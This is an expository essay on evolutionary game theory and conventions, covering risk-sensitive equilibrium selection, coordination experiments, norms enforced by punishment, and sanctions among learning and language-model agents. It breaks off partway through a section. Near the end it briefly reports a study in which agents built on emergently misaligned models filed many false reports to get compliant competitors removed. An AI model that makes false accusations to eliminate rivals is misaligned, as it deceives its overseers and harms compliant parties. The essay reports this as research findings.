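When half the population plays A, choosing A is a gamble between 4 and 0, while B yields 3 or 2. The standard models assume that agents care only about the average. Mohammadi, Gao and Zhang (2026), in *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games*, replaced the average with the entropic risk measure, which assigns to a random payoff *Z* the value

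(1/β) log E[*e*^(β*Z*)],

where E stands for the average over the possible results. As β approaches zero, this becomes the ordinary average. For small β it is roughly the average plus β/2 times the variance, so agents with a positive β like risk and agents with a negative β dislike it.

To find the switching threshold, we set the values of the two actions equal. The logarithms drop out, and what remains is the earlier formula with every payoff *y* replaced by *e*^(β*y*):

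*x*\* = (*e*^(β*d*) − *e*^(β*b*)) / ((*e*^(β*a*) − *e*^(β*c*)) + (*e*^(β*d*) − *e*^(β*b*))).

In the running example this gives the following figures:

| β | Value of A when half play A | Value of B when half play A | Switching threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| **−0.5** | 1.13 | 2.44 | 88% |
| **0** | 2 | 2.5 | 67% |
| **0.5** | 2.87 | 2.56 | 37% |
| **2** | 3.65 | 2.72 | 2% |

A large positive β makes agents look mainly at the best thing that could happen, which is the 4 from A. A large negative β makes them look mainly at the worst, and the worst result of B is 2 while that of A is 0. When mistakes are equally likely, the selected convention changes where the threshold crosses one half, which in the running example is at a β of about 0.28. Under logit choice the change comes at about 0.42. (These numbers depend on the units of payoff, and doubling all the payoffs would halve them.)

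Mohammadi and colleagues proved that this pattern holds in general. If one convention has the higher payoff and the other has the better worst case, there is a single value of β above which a large population selects the first and below which it selects the second. If the same convention is at least as good in both respects, and strictly better in one, risk attitude makes no difference. In the friendly game, for example, A gives a higher payoff when agents match and no lower a payoff when they don't. In coordination games with more than two actions, sufficiently risk-seeking agents still select the payoff-dominant convention.

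The change can be slow even past the cutoff. At a β of 0.3, all-A is stochastically stable, but 100 agents at all-B would still need to make 49 simultaneous mistakes to leave it. Risk-seeking agents can leave quickly only if their threshold is very low, which means they switch to A while it still earns less on average than B. With a β of 2, they switch when 3 percent of the population plays A. At that point A earns 0.12 on average and B earns 2.03, though the agents who switch will benefit if everyone else follows.

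Mohammadi, Fong and Zhang (2026), in *Heterogeneous Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning in Coordination Games*, show that a population can stay split if the risk-averse agents don't follow the risk-seeking ones to A. They use the payoffs of the running example and a population in which 30 percent of agents are risk-seeking, with a β of 2, and 70 percent are risk-averse, with a β of −0.5. Risk-seeking agents switch to A once 2 percent of the population plays it, and risk-averse agents switch at 88 percent. If all the risk-seeking agents play A and all the others play B, 30 percent of the population plays A, and nobody wants to change.

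In this split population, A-players earn 1.2 on average and B-players earn 2.3, for an overall average of 1.97. That is less than the 2 each would earn at all-B, and less than half the 4 each would earn at all-A. All the players face the same payoff table and agree that all-A would be best.

The split is also the only stochastically stable state. With 100 agents who revise one at a time, the fewest mistakes needed for each change are:

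| From | To all-B | To the split | To all-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All-B** | – | 3 | 58 |
| **The split** | 28 | – | 58 |
| **All-A** | 28 | 13 | – |

A tree for the split needs at least 3 + 13 = 16 mistakes, compared with 41 for all-B and 61 for all-A. In a large population, a split like this prevails if the share of risk-seeking agents is between twice their own threshold and one less than twice the other group's threshold, which here means between 4 and 76 percent. A split can prevail only if the two thresholds are more than half the population apart.

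The same paper examines how a planner could move a population to all-A by changing some agents' attitude to risk, which the designer of artificial agents may be able to do directly. If everyone starts with a β of 0 and the planner raises it to 2 for fewer than about 4 percent of agents, all-B still prevails. If the planner changes between 4 percent and a third, the population splits and average payoff falls below its starting value of 2, to as little as 1.92 when a sixth of the agents are changed. All-A is stochastically stable if the planner changes more than a third, which means 34 agents in a population of 100. Adding new risk-seeking agents to that population without changing the existing ones takes 51.

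Making a few agents even more fond of risk can't make up for changing too few of them. Once their own threshold is low enough, they all play A, and the other agents respond only to how many A-players there are. Changing more agents can make up for a smaller increase in β, but only up to a point. If the planner raises β only to 0.5, the required share rises from a third to 74 percent, and if β stays below 0.28, no share is enough.

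These minimum numbers are much too optimistic about what a planner would see. Mohammadi and colleagues don't guarantee how long the change takes, and their formulas suggest that it could take an extremely long time. With 34 risk-seeking agents out of 100, three mistakes lead from all-B to the split, but getting from the split to all-A takes another 33. Going back from all-A to the split takes 34, so all-A is selected by a margin of one mistake. Until those 33 mistakes happen close together, the population stays split and earns an average of about 2.01, hardly more than before the intervention. To avoid the wait, the planner would have to change 67 agents, who could carry the population past the two-thirds threshold on their own.

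## Do people in experiments settle on inefficient conventions?

People in experiments often settle on inefficient conventions, and the switching threshold predicts fairly well when they will. But most laboratory groups settle on the convention that their first few choices lead to, so these experiments test basins of attraction much more thoroughly than the long-run effect of rare mistakes.

### Large groups and pairs

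John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil published the best-known of these experiments in 1990. Groups of 14 to 16 students each chose an effort level from 1 to 7. Each student earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest effort in the group, minus 10 cents times her own effort (Crawford 1991, *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*). Everyone earned $1.30 if all chose 7, and 70 cents if all chose 1. A student who chose 7 while someone else chose 1 earned 10 cents.

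First-round choices varied widely, but within ten rounds 72 percent of the students had reached the lowest effort level. They seem to have understood the game, because when the experimenters made effort free for a few rounds, 96 percent reached level 7 by the fifth round. When effort became costly again, 84 percent dropped to level 1 within five rounds, even though nearly all of them had just chosen 7.

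Pairs with the same payoffs did much better if the partners stayed together. In those pairs, 90 percent of the students reached effort level 7 within seven rounds. Effort drifted with no clear trend when the students changed partners every round.

The switching threshold explains much of this difference. Suppose each of the others chooses 7 with probability *p* and 1 otherwise. Choosing 7 yields $1.30 if all the others choose 7 and 10 cents if any of them chooses 1, while choosing 1 always yields 70 cents. So 7 is the better choice only if everyone else chooses it with probability above one half. This requires *p* to be above 50 percent in a pair and above 95 percent in a group of 15, where *p*¹⁴ has to exceed one half. Students with a fixed partner also have a reason to choose 7 that the threshold leaves out, since high effort now may encourage the partner to match it later.

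Group size also affects coordination in groups smaller than 15. Di Girolamo (2015) found that groups of three coordinated more easily than groups of six.

Van Huyck and colleagues also ran a version in which payoffs depended on the group's median effort instead of its minimum. One person can't drag down the median of a group of nine. With a few minor exceptions, these groups settled within ten rounds on the level of their first-round median. In the main version of this game, members of a group at level 4 earned $1.00 each and could have earned $1.30 at level 7, but nobody gained by moving up alone, so an accident of the first round could lock a group into the lower payoff.

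### The same threshold with different stakes

If only the switching threshold mattered, games with the same threshold should have the same outcome. Battalio, Larry Samuelson and Van Huyck tested this in 2001 with groups of eight people who met in random pairs for 75 rounds. They used three games, all with a threshold of 80 percent:

| Loss from playing A when all others play B | A against A | A against B | B against A | B against B | Share playing A in round 1 | Share playing A in round 8 |
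|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **40** | 45 | 0 | 35 | 40 | 53% | 31% |
| **20** | 45 | 0 | 40 | 20 | 70% | 55% |
| **12** | 45 | 0 | 42 | 12 | 75% | 71% |

The shares come from *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games* (Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim, 2020), which pooled data from eight earlier experiments. The last row includes 64 people from a later experiment with equivalent payoffs. Efficient play was below the threshold in all three games from the start, and it declined faster when a wrong choice reduced payoffs more. Battalio and colleagues found that people followed the best response more closely when the stakes were higher. That fits logit choice, but here it hurts the players because the best response leads them to the worse convention.

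These games also differ in how much B's payoff varies. Depending on what the partner does, B yields 35 or 40 in the first game and 42 or 12 in the last. *Optimization incentive and relative riskiness in experimental coordination games* separated the effect of this variation from that of the stakes by keeping the ratio between the two actions' payoff ranges constant. Higher stakes then had no effect on how often people chose each action, but changing the ratio had a large effect. People seem to care how much an action's payoff can vary, which the threshold formula doesn't include.

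In 2000, Frederick Rankin, Van Huyck and Battalio found that efficient play became common even in games where it was the riskier choice. They changed the payoffs a little every round and shuffled the labels of the actions, so people could not simply repeat what had worked last time. One explanation is that people who face a new game each time need a principle that applies to all of them, and "choose what is best if we both choose it" is an easy one to find. Agents in the standard models learn which action to take but cannot learn a principle like this.

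### How well the basin predicts efficient play

The pooled data cover 970 people. After eight rounds, nearly everyone chose the efficient action in the two sets of payoffs that made it risk-dominant. Where it wasn't risk-dominant, the share choosing it ranged from 0 to 90 percent depending on the payoffs, and some sessions reached 100 percent. Risk dominance alone is a poor predictor, but efficient play became more common as the efficient action's basin of attraction grew.

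Most of the earlier experiments had used games with similar thresholds. To cover a wider range, Dal Bó and colleagues had 70 students play 16 games at once, for 15 rounds, with a new partner each round. In every game two efficient players got 90 points each and two safe players got 60, and only the payoffs from a mismatch varied. Seven of the games are shown here:

| Switching threshold | Efficient play in round 1 | Efficient play in round 15 |
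|---|---|---|
| **91%** | 40% | 9% |
| **80%** | 60% | 50% |
| **67%** | 44% | 10% |
| **47%** | 59% | 40% |
| **43%** | 63% | 57% |
| **32%** | 81% | 96% |
| **24%** | 84% | 97% |

The third row has the same threshold as the running example. Fewer than half the students began with the efficient action, and by the last round only a tenth still chose it.

If people follow the best response, efficient play should grow when it starts above the threshold and shrink when it starts below. This rule gives the right direction in 13 of the 16 games. In the three exceptions, which have thresholds between 43 and 55 percent, efficient play started above the threshold but declined. These results are averages over four sessions, which could differ sharply. In the game with a threshold of 43 percent, efficient play rose above 90 percent in one session and fell below 20 percent in another.

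A dislike of risk doesn't seem to explain the inefficient outcomes. Dal Bó and colleagues paid another 70 students in chances of winning a fixed $35 prize, with each point adding one percentage point to the chance. Under this scheme, the choice with the highest average points gives the best chance of the prize, however much a student dislikes risk. By the last round, these students' choices did not differ significantly from the other students' in any of the 16 games.

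How people played a game depended on what other games they were playing. When a game with a threshold of 62 percent was one of 16 on the screen, efficient play in it fell from 47 to 20 percent. When other students played only that game, efficient play started higher and grew with experience. The number of options doesn't seem to explain the difference, because a single game gave much the same result with five actions as with two. In the first round, students were also more likely to play efficiently in a game if the games next to it on the screen had larger efficient basins. Predictions based only on a game's payoffs will therefore sometimes be wrong.

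Networks had less influence than the theory would suggest in at least one experiment. According to *Equilibrium Selection in Network Coordination Games*, experienced players reached the payoff-dominant convention even though the other one was risk-dominant. For inexperienced groups, the shape of the network made no difference to their chance of reaching it. This is a reason to doubt that the safer action will spread through every small group of neighbours, but it doesn't refute Ellison's result about rings, which concerns much larger populations.

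### How people make mistakes

Two research teams have directly measured how people's mistakes vary with the situation. Lim and Neary (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation of Stochastic Adjustment Dynamics*, ran 12 sessions with 20 people each. In each of 200 rounds, everyone chose action *a* or *b* and earned the average payoff from playing with all the others. Some people in each group preferred that everyone choose *a*, and the rest preferred that everyone choose *b*. In one version, 11 people each earned 57 points if everyone chose *a* and 43 if everyone chose *b*, while the other nine each earned 33 and 67.

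After each round, people saw only their own earnings and how many had chosen each action. More than 92 percent of their choices were best responses to the previous round. The groups still moved between basins of attraction 5 to 27 times per session, so groups of 20 people can leave a self-enforcing pattern within a couple of hundred rounds.

Some deviations were much more likely than others. When *a* was the best response in the version just described, people who preferred *a* chose *b* about 2 percent of the time, while people who preferred *b* did so 21 percent of the time. Someone who had deviated in one round did so again in the next about half the time, compared with 3 or 4 percent for someone who had just chosen the best response. This contradicts the usual assumption that mistakes are independent from one round to the next. Some participants reported afterwards that they had deviated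 to show others that they were unhappy with the situation, which supports Naidu, Hwang and Bowles's idea of intentional deviation. Deviations became less common as the sessions went on.

Lim and Neary also found that people deviated less when the best response had a higher payoff, but that the payoff from deviating made no difference. If that is right, it supports Bergin and Lipman's suggestion that people experiment less when they are doing well, and contradicts logit choice, in which only the difference between the two payoffs matters. But the evidence is thin, because the effect of the best response's payoff was negative and statistically significant in only 4 of the 12 sessions. The design also makes the two payoffs hard to separate, because whenever another person switches from *a* to *b*, the payoff of *a* falls and the payoff of *b* rises.

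Everyone in the running example prefers all-A, but whether all-A would prevail if they made mistakes at the rates Lim and Neary measured depends on the version of the experiment. In one version, the 11 people who preferred *a* deviated 2.3 percent of the time when *a* was the best response and 15.8 percent of the time when *b* was. For all-A to prevail in a large population, the first rate has to be less than roughly the square of the second, which is 2.5 percent, so all-A would narrowly prevail. In another version the rates were 6.5 and 12.6 percent, and all-B would prevail. People's tendency to deviate toward the convention they prefer is therefore strong enough to matter for the long-run prediction, but does not reliably reverse it.

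Mäs and Nax (2016), in *A behavioral study of “noise” in coordination games*, found by contrast that people deviated less often when doing so would lower their payoff more, as logit choice predicts. Participants interacted on networks, and 96 percent of their decisions were best responses. Some people deviated more than others, but there was little sign that deviations clustered in time. One possible reason for the different result is that Lim and Neary told people everyone's payoffs, and Mäs and Nax did not. People who don't know what others want have less reason to use a deviation as a signal.

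Mäs and Helbing (2020), in *Random Deviations Improve Micro–Macro Predictions*, used a similar design and also tested whether rare deviations can change a whole group's behaviour. They placed 20 people on a ring, each linked to four others, and had them choose red or blue for 150 rounds. Each person earned one unit per neighbour who chose the same colour, plus a bonus for choosing their assigned colour, which was red for half of them and blue for the rest. If everyone began with their assigned colour and then made no mistakes, the ring would stay mixed forever.

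With a bonus of one unit, two well-placed deviations are enough to start a chain of best responses that turns the whole ring one colour, but with a bonus of three units such deviations die out. As predicted, all three groups with the small bonus soon settled on a single colour and kept it, and all three with the large bonus stayed mixed to the end. Logit choice also fitted well how the frequency of deviations varied with the size of the loss. At the fitted noise level, people would choose an action 18 percent of the time if it lost them one unit, and about 1 percent of the time if it lost them three.

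This is probably the most direct evidence that rare mistakes can decide what a group does, although neither colour was better for everyone. Together, the measurements rule out the idea that people make all mistakes with equal probability. Logit choice is a reasonable first approximation when people know little about each other. When people know that they want different things, a model also has to include who would gain from a change.

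### Getting out of a bad convention

A convention that used to suit people can persist after their preferences change. In *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2021) gradually changed group members' preferences. Each person had to weigh the gain from leaving the old norm against the loss from not matching the others. A threshold model, in which people switch once enough others have done so, correctly predicted whether the norm would change in 96 percent of the groups.

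When participants chose the penalty for non-conformity, they set it too high, and harmful norms persisted as a result. Those who started a change tended to tolerate risk more and dislike conformity more than the others. A group's chance of abandoning a harmful norm may therefore depend on a few unusual members, whom a model with identical agents would leave out.

People can also find it easier to escape an inefficient convention if they can see each other trying. In *Overcoming Coordination Failure in a Critical Mass Game* (Masiliūnas, 2017), people could pay to reveal their action to the rest of the group. No group escaped when revealing was expensive, but half of them did when it was cheap. Someone who switches unnoticed bears the loss without encouraging anyone else to follow.

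Letting people choose their partners works even better. Arno Riedl, Ingrid Rohde and Martin Strobel showed this in 2016 with minimum-effort games like those in which Van Huyck's large groups had failed to coordinate efficiently. When people could choose whom to interact with, both medium-sized and large groups reached the efficient outcome, and total earnings were 40 to 60 percent higher than without that choice. In the early rounds, people who put in high effort excluded those who didn't, and the excluded people then raised their effort.

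This partly confirms Oechssler's theory that mobility helps the better convention, but the mechanism is different. Agents in his model leave a bad town for a better one, whereas in the experiment the threat of exclusion changed how people behaved. Excluding a low-effort player also stops her from reducing everyone else's earnings, which depend on the lowest effort in the group.

### The QWERTY dispute

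In a laboratory we know which convention is better because the experimenter chose the payoffs. VoxEU's *Social tipping points and forecasting norm change* points out that outside the laboratory it is hard to know whether a norm reflects what people currently want or has merely outlasted an earlier preference. The long argument about the QWERTY keyboard is an example.

The economic historian Paul David made QWERTY the standard example of lock-in in 1985. In his account, typewriter makers of the 1870s arranged the letters partly to keep the type bars from jamming. Typists learned the layout, employers bought the machines that typists knew how to use, and the layout survived after jamming was no longer a problem. August Dvorak patented a rival layout in 1936, and David cited US Navy experiments in which retraining typists on it paid for itself within ten days of full-time work.

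Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis challenged this in 1990. They argued that the Navy's experiments were badly controlled and that Dvorak himself had probably been involved in them. They also cited a 1956 government study in which typists retrained on the Dvorak layout needed more than 25 days of practice, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed. With further training, they improved less than typists who had stayed with QWERTY.

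Liebowitz and Margolis make the stronger case about keyboards, because the evidence that Dvorak's layout is much faster is weak. They also argued that a small advantage may not justify retraining. If so, staying with QWERTY is not a mistake, even if a society starting from scratch would choose another layout.

QWERTY may also no longer be much of a coordination problem. A typist can now change the layout on her own computer in a few seconds, and she loses little if nobody else does the same. The time it would take her to learn another layout may be enough to explain why she stays with QWERTY.

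Foot binding is a stronger example of an inefficient convention. The harm was obvious, and the practice ended suddenly, as one would expect if many families had been waiting for others to stop.

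## What changes when a convention is enforced by punishment?

A family that stopped binding its daughters' feet hurt their marriage prospects, even if nobody set out to punish the family. By contrast, a European gentleman who ignored a challenge to a duel lost his honour because others condemned him. Young cites duelling as a stark example of social pressure sustaining an extremely harmful norm. The standard models leave out such penalties. Hwang and colleagues, for instance, mention violent enforcement and government sanctions but leave them to future work.

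Punishment can turn a rule that people would otherwise abandon into a self-sustaining convention. When two conventions are already self-sustaining, punishment can also move the threshold for switching between them in either direction.

### How a fine creates a convention

Lowering the 4 in the running example to 2.5 turns it into a prisoner's dilemma, in which only all-B can last. Now suppose that every A-player imposes a fine of 1 on each B-player she meets. A B-player who meets an A-player then gets 2 instead of 3, which is less than the 2.5 she would get by playing A, so all-A becomes self-sustaining. All-B remains self-sustaining, so the game is now a coordination game, with a threshold of 80 percent. Any fine above one half makes all-A self-sustaining, and larger fines lower the threshold.

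Someone who fines others usually loses something by doing so, such as time, or risks a fight. An agent who plays A but never fines anyone is a "second-order free rider", because she benefits from the others' enforcement without contributing to it. If agents at all-A err once in a hundred meetings and the punisher loses a third of a point with each fine, the free rider gains only one three-hundredth of a point per meeting, but no gain from punishing offsets this advantage. Once fewer than half of the A-players impose fines, the expected fine drops below one half, and B again earns more than A.

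Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson modelled this problem in 1992. *Group Cooperation without Group Selection* (Krasnow, Delton and colleagues, 2015) describes two versions of the model. In one, a punisher can benefit from making free riders cooperate later. Punishing is then advantageous while punishers are rare, but once they are common, individuals do better by leaving the punishing to others. According to Henrich and Boyd (2001), this mechanism can't raise punishers above a modest share of the population.

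In the other version, punishers also punish anyone who fails to punish. The burden of punishing shrinks at each level because there are fewer lapses to punish. If agents break the rule in 1 meeting out of 100, and their partners fail to punish them 1 time in 100, a failure to punish happens only about once in 10,000 meetings. Boyd and Richerson avoided an endless series of levels by having the same agents punish every kind of lapse, including a failure to punish someone who had failed to punish.

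Under these assumptions, punishment can stabilise almost any behaviour, including harmful behaviour. Suppose a group requires each member to burn one point's worth of food every day and fines anyone who refuses two points. A member who refuses saves one point and loses two, and a member who won't help to fine her is fined too. Everyone would be a point a day better off if they all stopped, but nobody gains by stopping alone. The rule can last if the fine is larger than what a member saves by disobeying, whether or not the rule does any good.

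Stability alone therefore can't explain why many enforced norms are useful. One common answer is that groups with useful norms outcompete other groups. Krasnow and colleagues think theorists turned to this answer too soon, partly because they doubt that people punish those who fail to punish. In their simulations, agents punish only sometimes and belong to several overlapping groups. A free rider remembers who punished her and cooperates when that agent is present. Punishers then gain more than they lose by punishing, and cooperation evolves without competition between groups. But we can't tell from these simulations whether harmful norms would also evolve, because the agents couldn't punish cooperators.

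*Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms* found that people sometimes enforce harmful norms in the laboratory. Participants may have felt that others should match their contributions, or that anyone with resources should share them. The experiment doesn't show which of these they felt, and they may not have known.

### What fines do to the running example

With the 4 restored, both conventions sustain themselves without punishment, and fines change how hard each one is to leave. Let *s* be the size of the fine. If B-players fine the A-players they meet, an A-player gets −*s* from a B-player instead of 0. In the threshold formula, *d* − *b* rises from 2 to 2 + *s*, and the threshold rises from 2/3 to

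(2 + *s*) / (3 + *s*).

If A-players fine the B-players they meet, a B-player gets 3 − *s* from an A-player. Then *a* − *c* rises from 1 to 1 + *s*, and the threshold falls to

2 / (3 + *s*).

This equals one half when the fine is 1, so any larger fine makes A risk-dominant.

Enforcement can entrench either convention. With a hundred agents and equally likely mistakes, leaving all-B takes 67 mistakes without fines, 84 if B-players impose fines of 3, and 34 if A-players do. Under logit choice, fines also make mistakes rarer. At a temperature of 0.5, an agent at all-B plays A about 2 percent of the time without fines, but only about once in 22,000 choices if playing A brings a fine of 3.

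Suppose each fine costs the punisher *k*. When B-players fine A-players, they get only 3 − *k* from an A-player, which makes B less attractive, so the fines raise the threshold only if *s* is greater than 2*k*. When A-players fine B-players, they get −*k* from a B-player, and A becomes risk-dominant only if *s* is greater than 1 + *k*. In both cases the cost weakens the fine's effect, and a high enough cost reverses it.

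Experiments often let a punisher pay 1 to take 3 from someone else. The last column of this table uses those numbers:

| Who fines whom | Threshold if fining is free | Threshold if each fine costs *k* | With *s* = 3 and *k* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **B-players fine A-players** | (2 + *s*) / (3 + *s*) | (2 + *s*) / (3 + *s* + *k*) | 71% |
| **A-players fine B-players** | 2 / (3 + *s*) | (2 + *k*) / (3 + *s* + *k*) | 43% |
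| **Each side fines the other** | (2 + *s*) / (3 + 2*s*) | (2 + *s* + *k*) / (3 + 2*s* + 2*k*) | 55% |
| **Everyone fines B-players** | (2 − *s*) / 3 | (2 − *s*) / 3 | All-B can't last |

When followers of each convention fine followers of the other, the threshold moves toward one half but never reaches it, so all-B stays risk-dominant. Under logit choice, both conventions become harder to leave because an agent who deviates from either one now loses more.

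*Conditions for the Emergence of Shared Norms in Populations with Incompatible Preferences* distinguishes between punishing people who act differently from oneself and punishing people who act against one's own preference. The second kind of punishment would lead even B-players to fine each other, as in the last row, because B-players in the running example would rather meet A-players. The cost of fining then has no effect on the threshold, because an agent pays it whenever she meets a B-player, whichever action she chose herself. Once the fine exceeds 2, playing A is better even when everyone else plays B.

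An outside authority that fined every B-player would have the same effect. Fines imposed by A-players alone can't, however large, because when everyone plays B there are no A-players to impose them. A new convention has to spread some way before its followers can enforce it, while the whole population can already enforce the old one.

### How enforced norms change

The history of duelling suggests how strong that defence can be. Young cites nine failed attempts to enforce a ban on it in nineteenth-century France. Legislators and opinion makers were in the best position to lead a change, but they were also very exposed to public pressure and had much to lose. In the running example, if B-players fine A-players *s*, an authority has to fine B-players more than 2 + *s* to make a lone agent switch to A.

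The duelling norm survived even as duels became more deadly, first when rapiers replaced broadswords in the late 1500s and again when pistols replaced rapiers in the eighteenth century. French duellists later adapted by returning to rapiers and adopting rules that limited the risk of serious injury. Duellists in England and the United States kept using pistols.

Edicts against foot binding failed too. According to Gerry Mackie's account, which Young follows, reformers succeeded by organising families into "natural foot societies". Members pledged not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. In terms of the running example, the pledge about daughters made many families switch to A together. The pledge about sons worked like a fine on B-players and also made A-players deal with each other more often.

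Young argues that norms generally persist for a long time, even after the reasons for them have gone, and then shift suddenly once enough people have changed. For example, the United States changed its pension rules in the early 1960s so that people could retire at 62 with essentially the same expected benefits as at 65, but many still retired at exactly 65 until well into the 1990s.

Norms also tend to be uniform within a community and to vary between communities. Young and Mary Burke studied Illinois contracts under which a landowner and a tenant farmer share the harvest. More than 98 percent gave the landowner a half, two fifths or a third. Half was customary in the north, and the smaller shares in the south. In one northern county almost every contract split the harvest equally, although the best farms were nearly twice as productive as the worst. An unrecorded common cause could produce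 some of this uniformity, but it would be a strange coincidence if it led to exactly these simple fractions.

We should expect local uniformity and global diversity if chance determines which convention each community reaches first and communities rarely switch afterwards. The harvest shares didn't need punishment to last, because people treated a familiar fraction as the natural one. Where people do punish deviations, the differences between communities should last even longer.

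### Learning agents that punish each other

*Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment with reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial and error which actions bring reward. Their world contained a berry whose poison took effect only after a delay, so the agents had trouble learning what had harmed them. They learned to avoid the berry better when eating it was taboo, meaning that other agents punished it.

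Surprisingly, adding a pointless taboo on a harmless berry raised the agents' overall returns further. It helped them learn how to enforce and obey rules in general, so they enforced the useful rule better. An earlier version of the work, *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2020), found the benefit in the middle stages of learning. The researchers chose the taboos, so the experiments examine how agents learn to enforce a given rule, not which rule they would settle on.

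Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, let rules emerge among agents that can "zap" each other as a punishment. All agents can see every zap and the situation in which it happened. Each agent uses this record to train a classifier, a small neural network that predicts whether the group would disapprove of a given behaviour. An agent receives an internal reward for zapping when its classifier predicts disapproval and an internal penalty for zapping when it doesn't.

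In one of the two test games, agents plant and eat red, green and blue berries. Each colour grows faster the more common it is, so the group does best by planting only one colour. Half the agents get twice as much reward from red berries as from the others, and the other half get twice as much from green. Planting takes time that an agent could spend eating, so each agent has an incentive to leave the planting to others.

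Groups with the classifier converged on one colour more often than groups without it, and their returns rose even after subtracting the harm from punishment. The amount of zapping didn't fall in either game, so the gains must have come from using it differently. But some groups settled on blue, which no agent prefers. If the agents happen to plant a lot of blue early in training and punish those who don't work, the classifiers learn to classify planting blue as approved, and the agents then punish departures from it. Switching to red would leave half the agents better off and give the others the same reward per berry. Vinitsky and colleagues call this a bandwagon effect, because the agents amplify weak patterns in initially random behaviour.

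The learned norms also depended on when the researchers stopped training the classifiers, which was after 50 million steps. When they let training continue in the other game, returns rose quickly and then fell. One possible reason is that once punishment has suppressed a behaviour, the classifier receives no more examples of it and stops predicting the group's disapproval. Successful enforcement can therefore remove the evidence that agents need to keep enforcing the norm.

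### Sanctions among language models

Populations of language models can settle on shared conventions without sanctions. Researchers have mostly tested sanctions in public goods games, which are prisoner's dilemmas with several players. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play 15 rounds. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens and chose between two groups, only one of which allowed its members to reward or punish each other. Each group multiplied its members' contributions by 1.6 and shared the total equally among them. Each token spent on punishment took three from its target.

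Agents running on Llama-3.3-70B contributed 18.7 tokens on average, about as much as the people in the human experiment that inspired the design. They nearly always joined the group with sanctions, but they almost always used rewards, while the people punished more than they rewarded. Agents running on OpenAI's early reasoning models often failed to cooperate. Among o1-mini agents, 69 percent contributed a quarter of their tokens or less, and they chose the group with sanctions only 28 percent of the time. These models are old, and newer ones may behave differently.

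Later studies have also found that language models use punishment less effectively than people do. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), adding punishment to a public goods game slightly lowered contributions at every model size tested. Agents who contributed more tended to be punished more, which is like B-players fining A-players. Agents showed almost no sign of retaliating from one round to the next.

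Language models seem reluctant to propose peer punishment. *Internal vs. External* (2026) had agents deliberate about rules for their own society in 30 runs. They often proposed penalties, but always ones that an overseer or the simulation itself would administer. No run produced a rule telling agents to give up some of their own payoff to punish each other, although an evolutionary search over rule sets did. The agents' preference has some merit, since a central fine can end a bad convention that nobody has yet begun to leave. But it requires someone who has the power to impose the fine and who chooses the right rule.

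Milder sanctions don't necessarily work either. In *Behavior is Not Enough*, Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026) let agents rate each other and form groups based on those ratings. Agents who contributed less than their partners received lower ratings and had weaker ties afterwards, but this barely changed what they contributed next. Discussion within the group had a much larger effect. Groups excluded fewer than 1 percent of their members, so the experiment hardly tested the threat of exclusion, which had worked well with people. It also used small models, and larger ones might respond more to their reputations.

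Agents can also use enforcement against those who follow the rules. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) studied simulated markets and a shared fishery in which agents could report each other for breaking norms. Under the simplest system, any report removed its target. Half the agents ran on models that had learned bad behaviour from unrelated training data, such as bad medical advice. When these agents competed for users, they filed many false reports, and compliant agents disappeared nearly as fast as violators. In the fishery, their reports were mostly accurate, probably because overfishing by others hurt them too.

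A penalty that applies equally to both actions lowers everyone's payoffs without changing the switching threshold, so an enforcement system has to distinguish those who break the norm from those who follow it. Ye and Steinhardt improved enforcement by tracking how reliable each agent's reports had been and increasing penalties for repeated abuse. Their best system wrongly removed about half as many compliant agents as the simplest one while removing violators equally well, though no system was best in every setting.

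## Do reinforcement learners choose the safe action over the better one?

Reinforcement learners usually settle on B in the running example, because they first try A while their partners are still acting at random. Several learning rules lead to A instead, but they need extra information about the other agents, control over the training, or a lot of time.

A reinforcement learner doesn't have to know the payoffs, or even that another agent exists. In the simplest form of Q-learning, it keeps an estimate of what each action earns and corrects it after every reward:

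new estimate = old estimate + λ × (reward − old estimate),

where λ, between 0 and 1, sets how fast it learns. It mostly takes the action with the higher estimate, but sometimes explores by trying another. Policy-gradient methods skip the choice between estimates and directly raise the probability of actions that did better than expected.

### What a random partner teaches

In *Pareto Actor-Critic for Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Christianos, Papoudakis and Albrecht (2022) explain the problem using the same payoffs as the running example. Early in training, both agents choose almost at random. A then earns 4 half the time and 0 half the time, an average of 2, while B averages 2.5. So each agent shifts towards B, which makes A worse for the other. When the partner plays A 40 percent of the time, A averages 1.6 and B 2.4. At 20 percent, the averages are 0.8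 and 2.2.

This is the calculation that defines risk dominance, so in a symmetric game with two actions, early exploration favours the same convention as stochastic stability. Exploration does this by putting the learners in the larger basin of attraction at the start, whereas stochastic stability depends on how often they would leave each convention later. If we only see that a group of learners ended up at all-B, we can't tell which mechanism was responsible.

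Suppose two learners have settled on A but still choose between A and B at random 20 percent of the time. Each then plays A 90 percent of the time, so A pays 3.6 on average and B pays 2.9. They would have to choose at random more than two thirds of the time before B had the higher average payoff. Moderate exploration therefore does little harm to a good convention that already exists, though it can prevent one from forming.

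A small group may, by luck, start with more than two thirds of its agents picking A. If each agent picks its first action at random, the chance of this is 17 percent for ten agents and about 1 in 2,300 for a hundred.

### The climbing game

With more than two actions, early exploration can lead to a poor convention even when the best one is risk-dominant over it. Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, studied a "climbing game" in which two agents always receive the same reward:

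| | a0 | a1 | a2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **b0** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **b1** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| **b2** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

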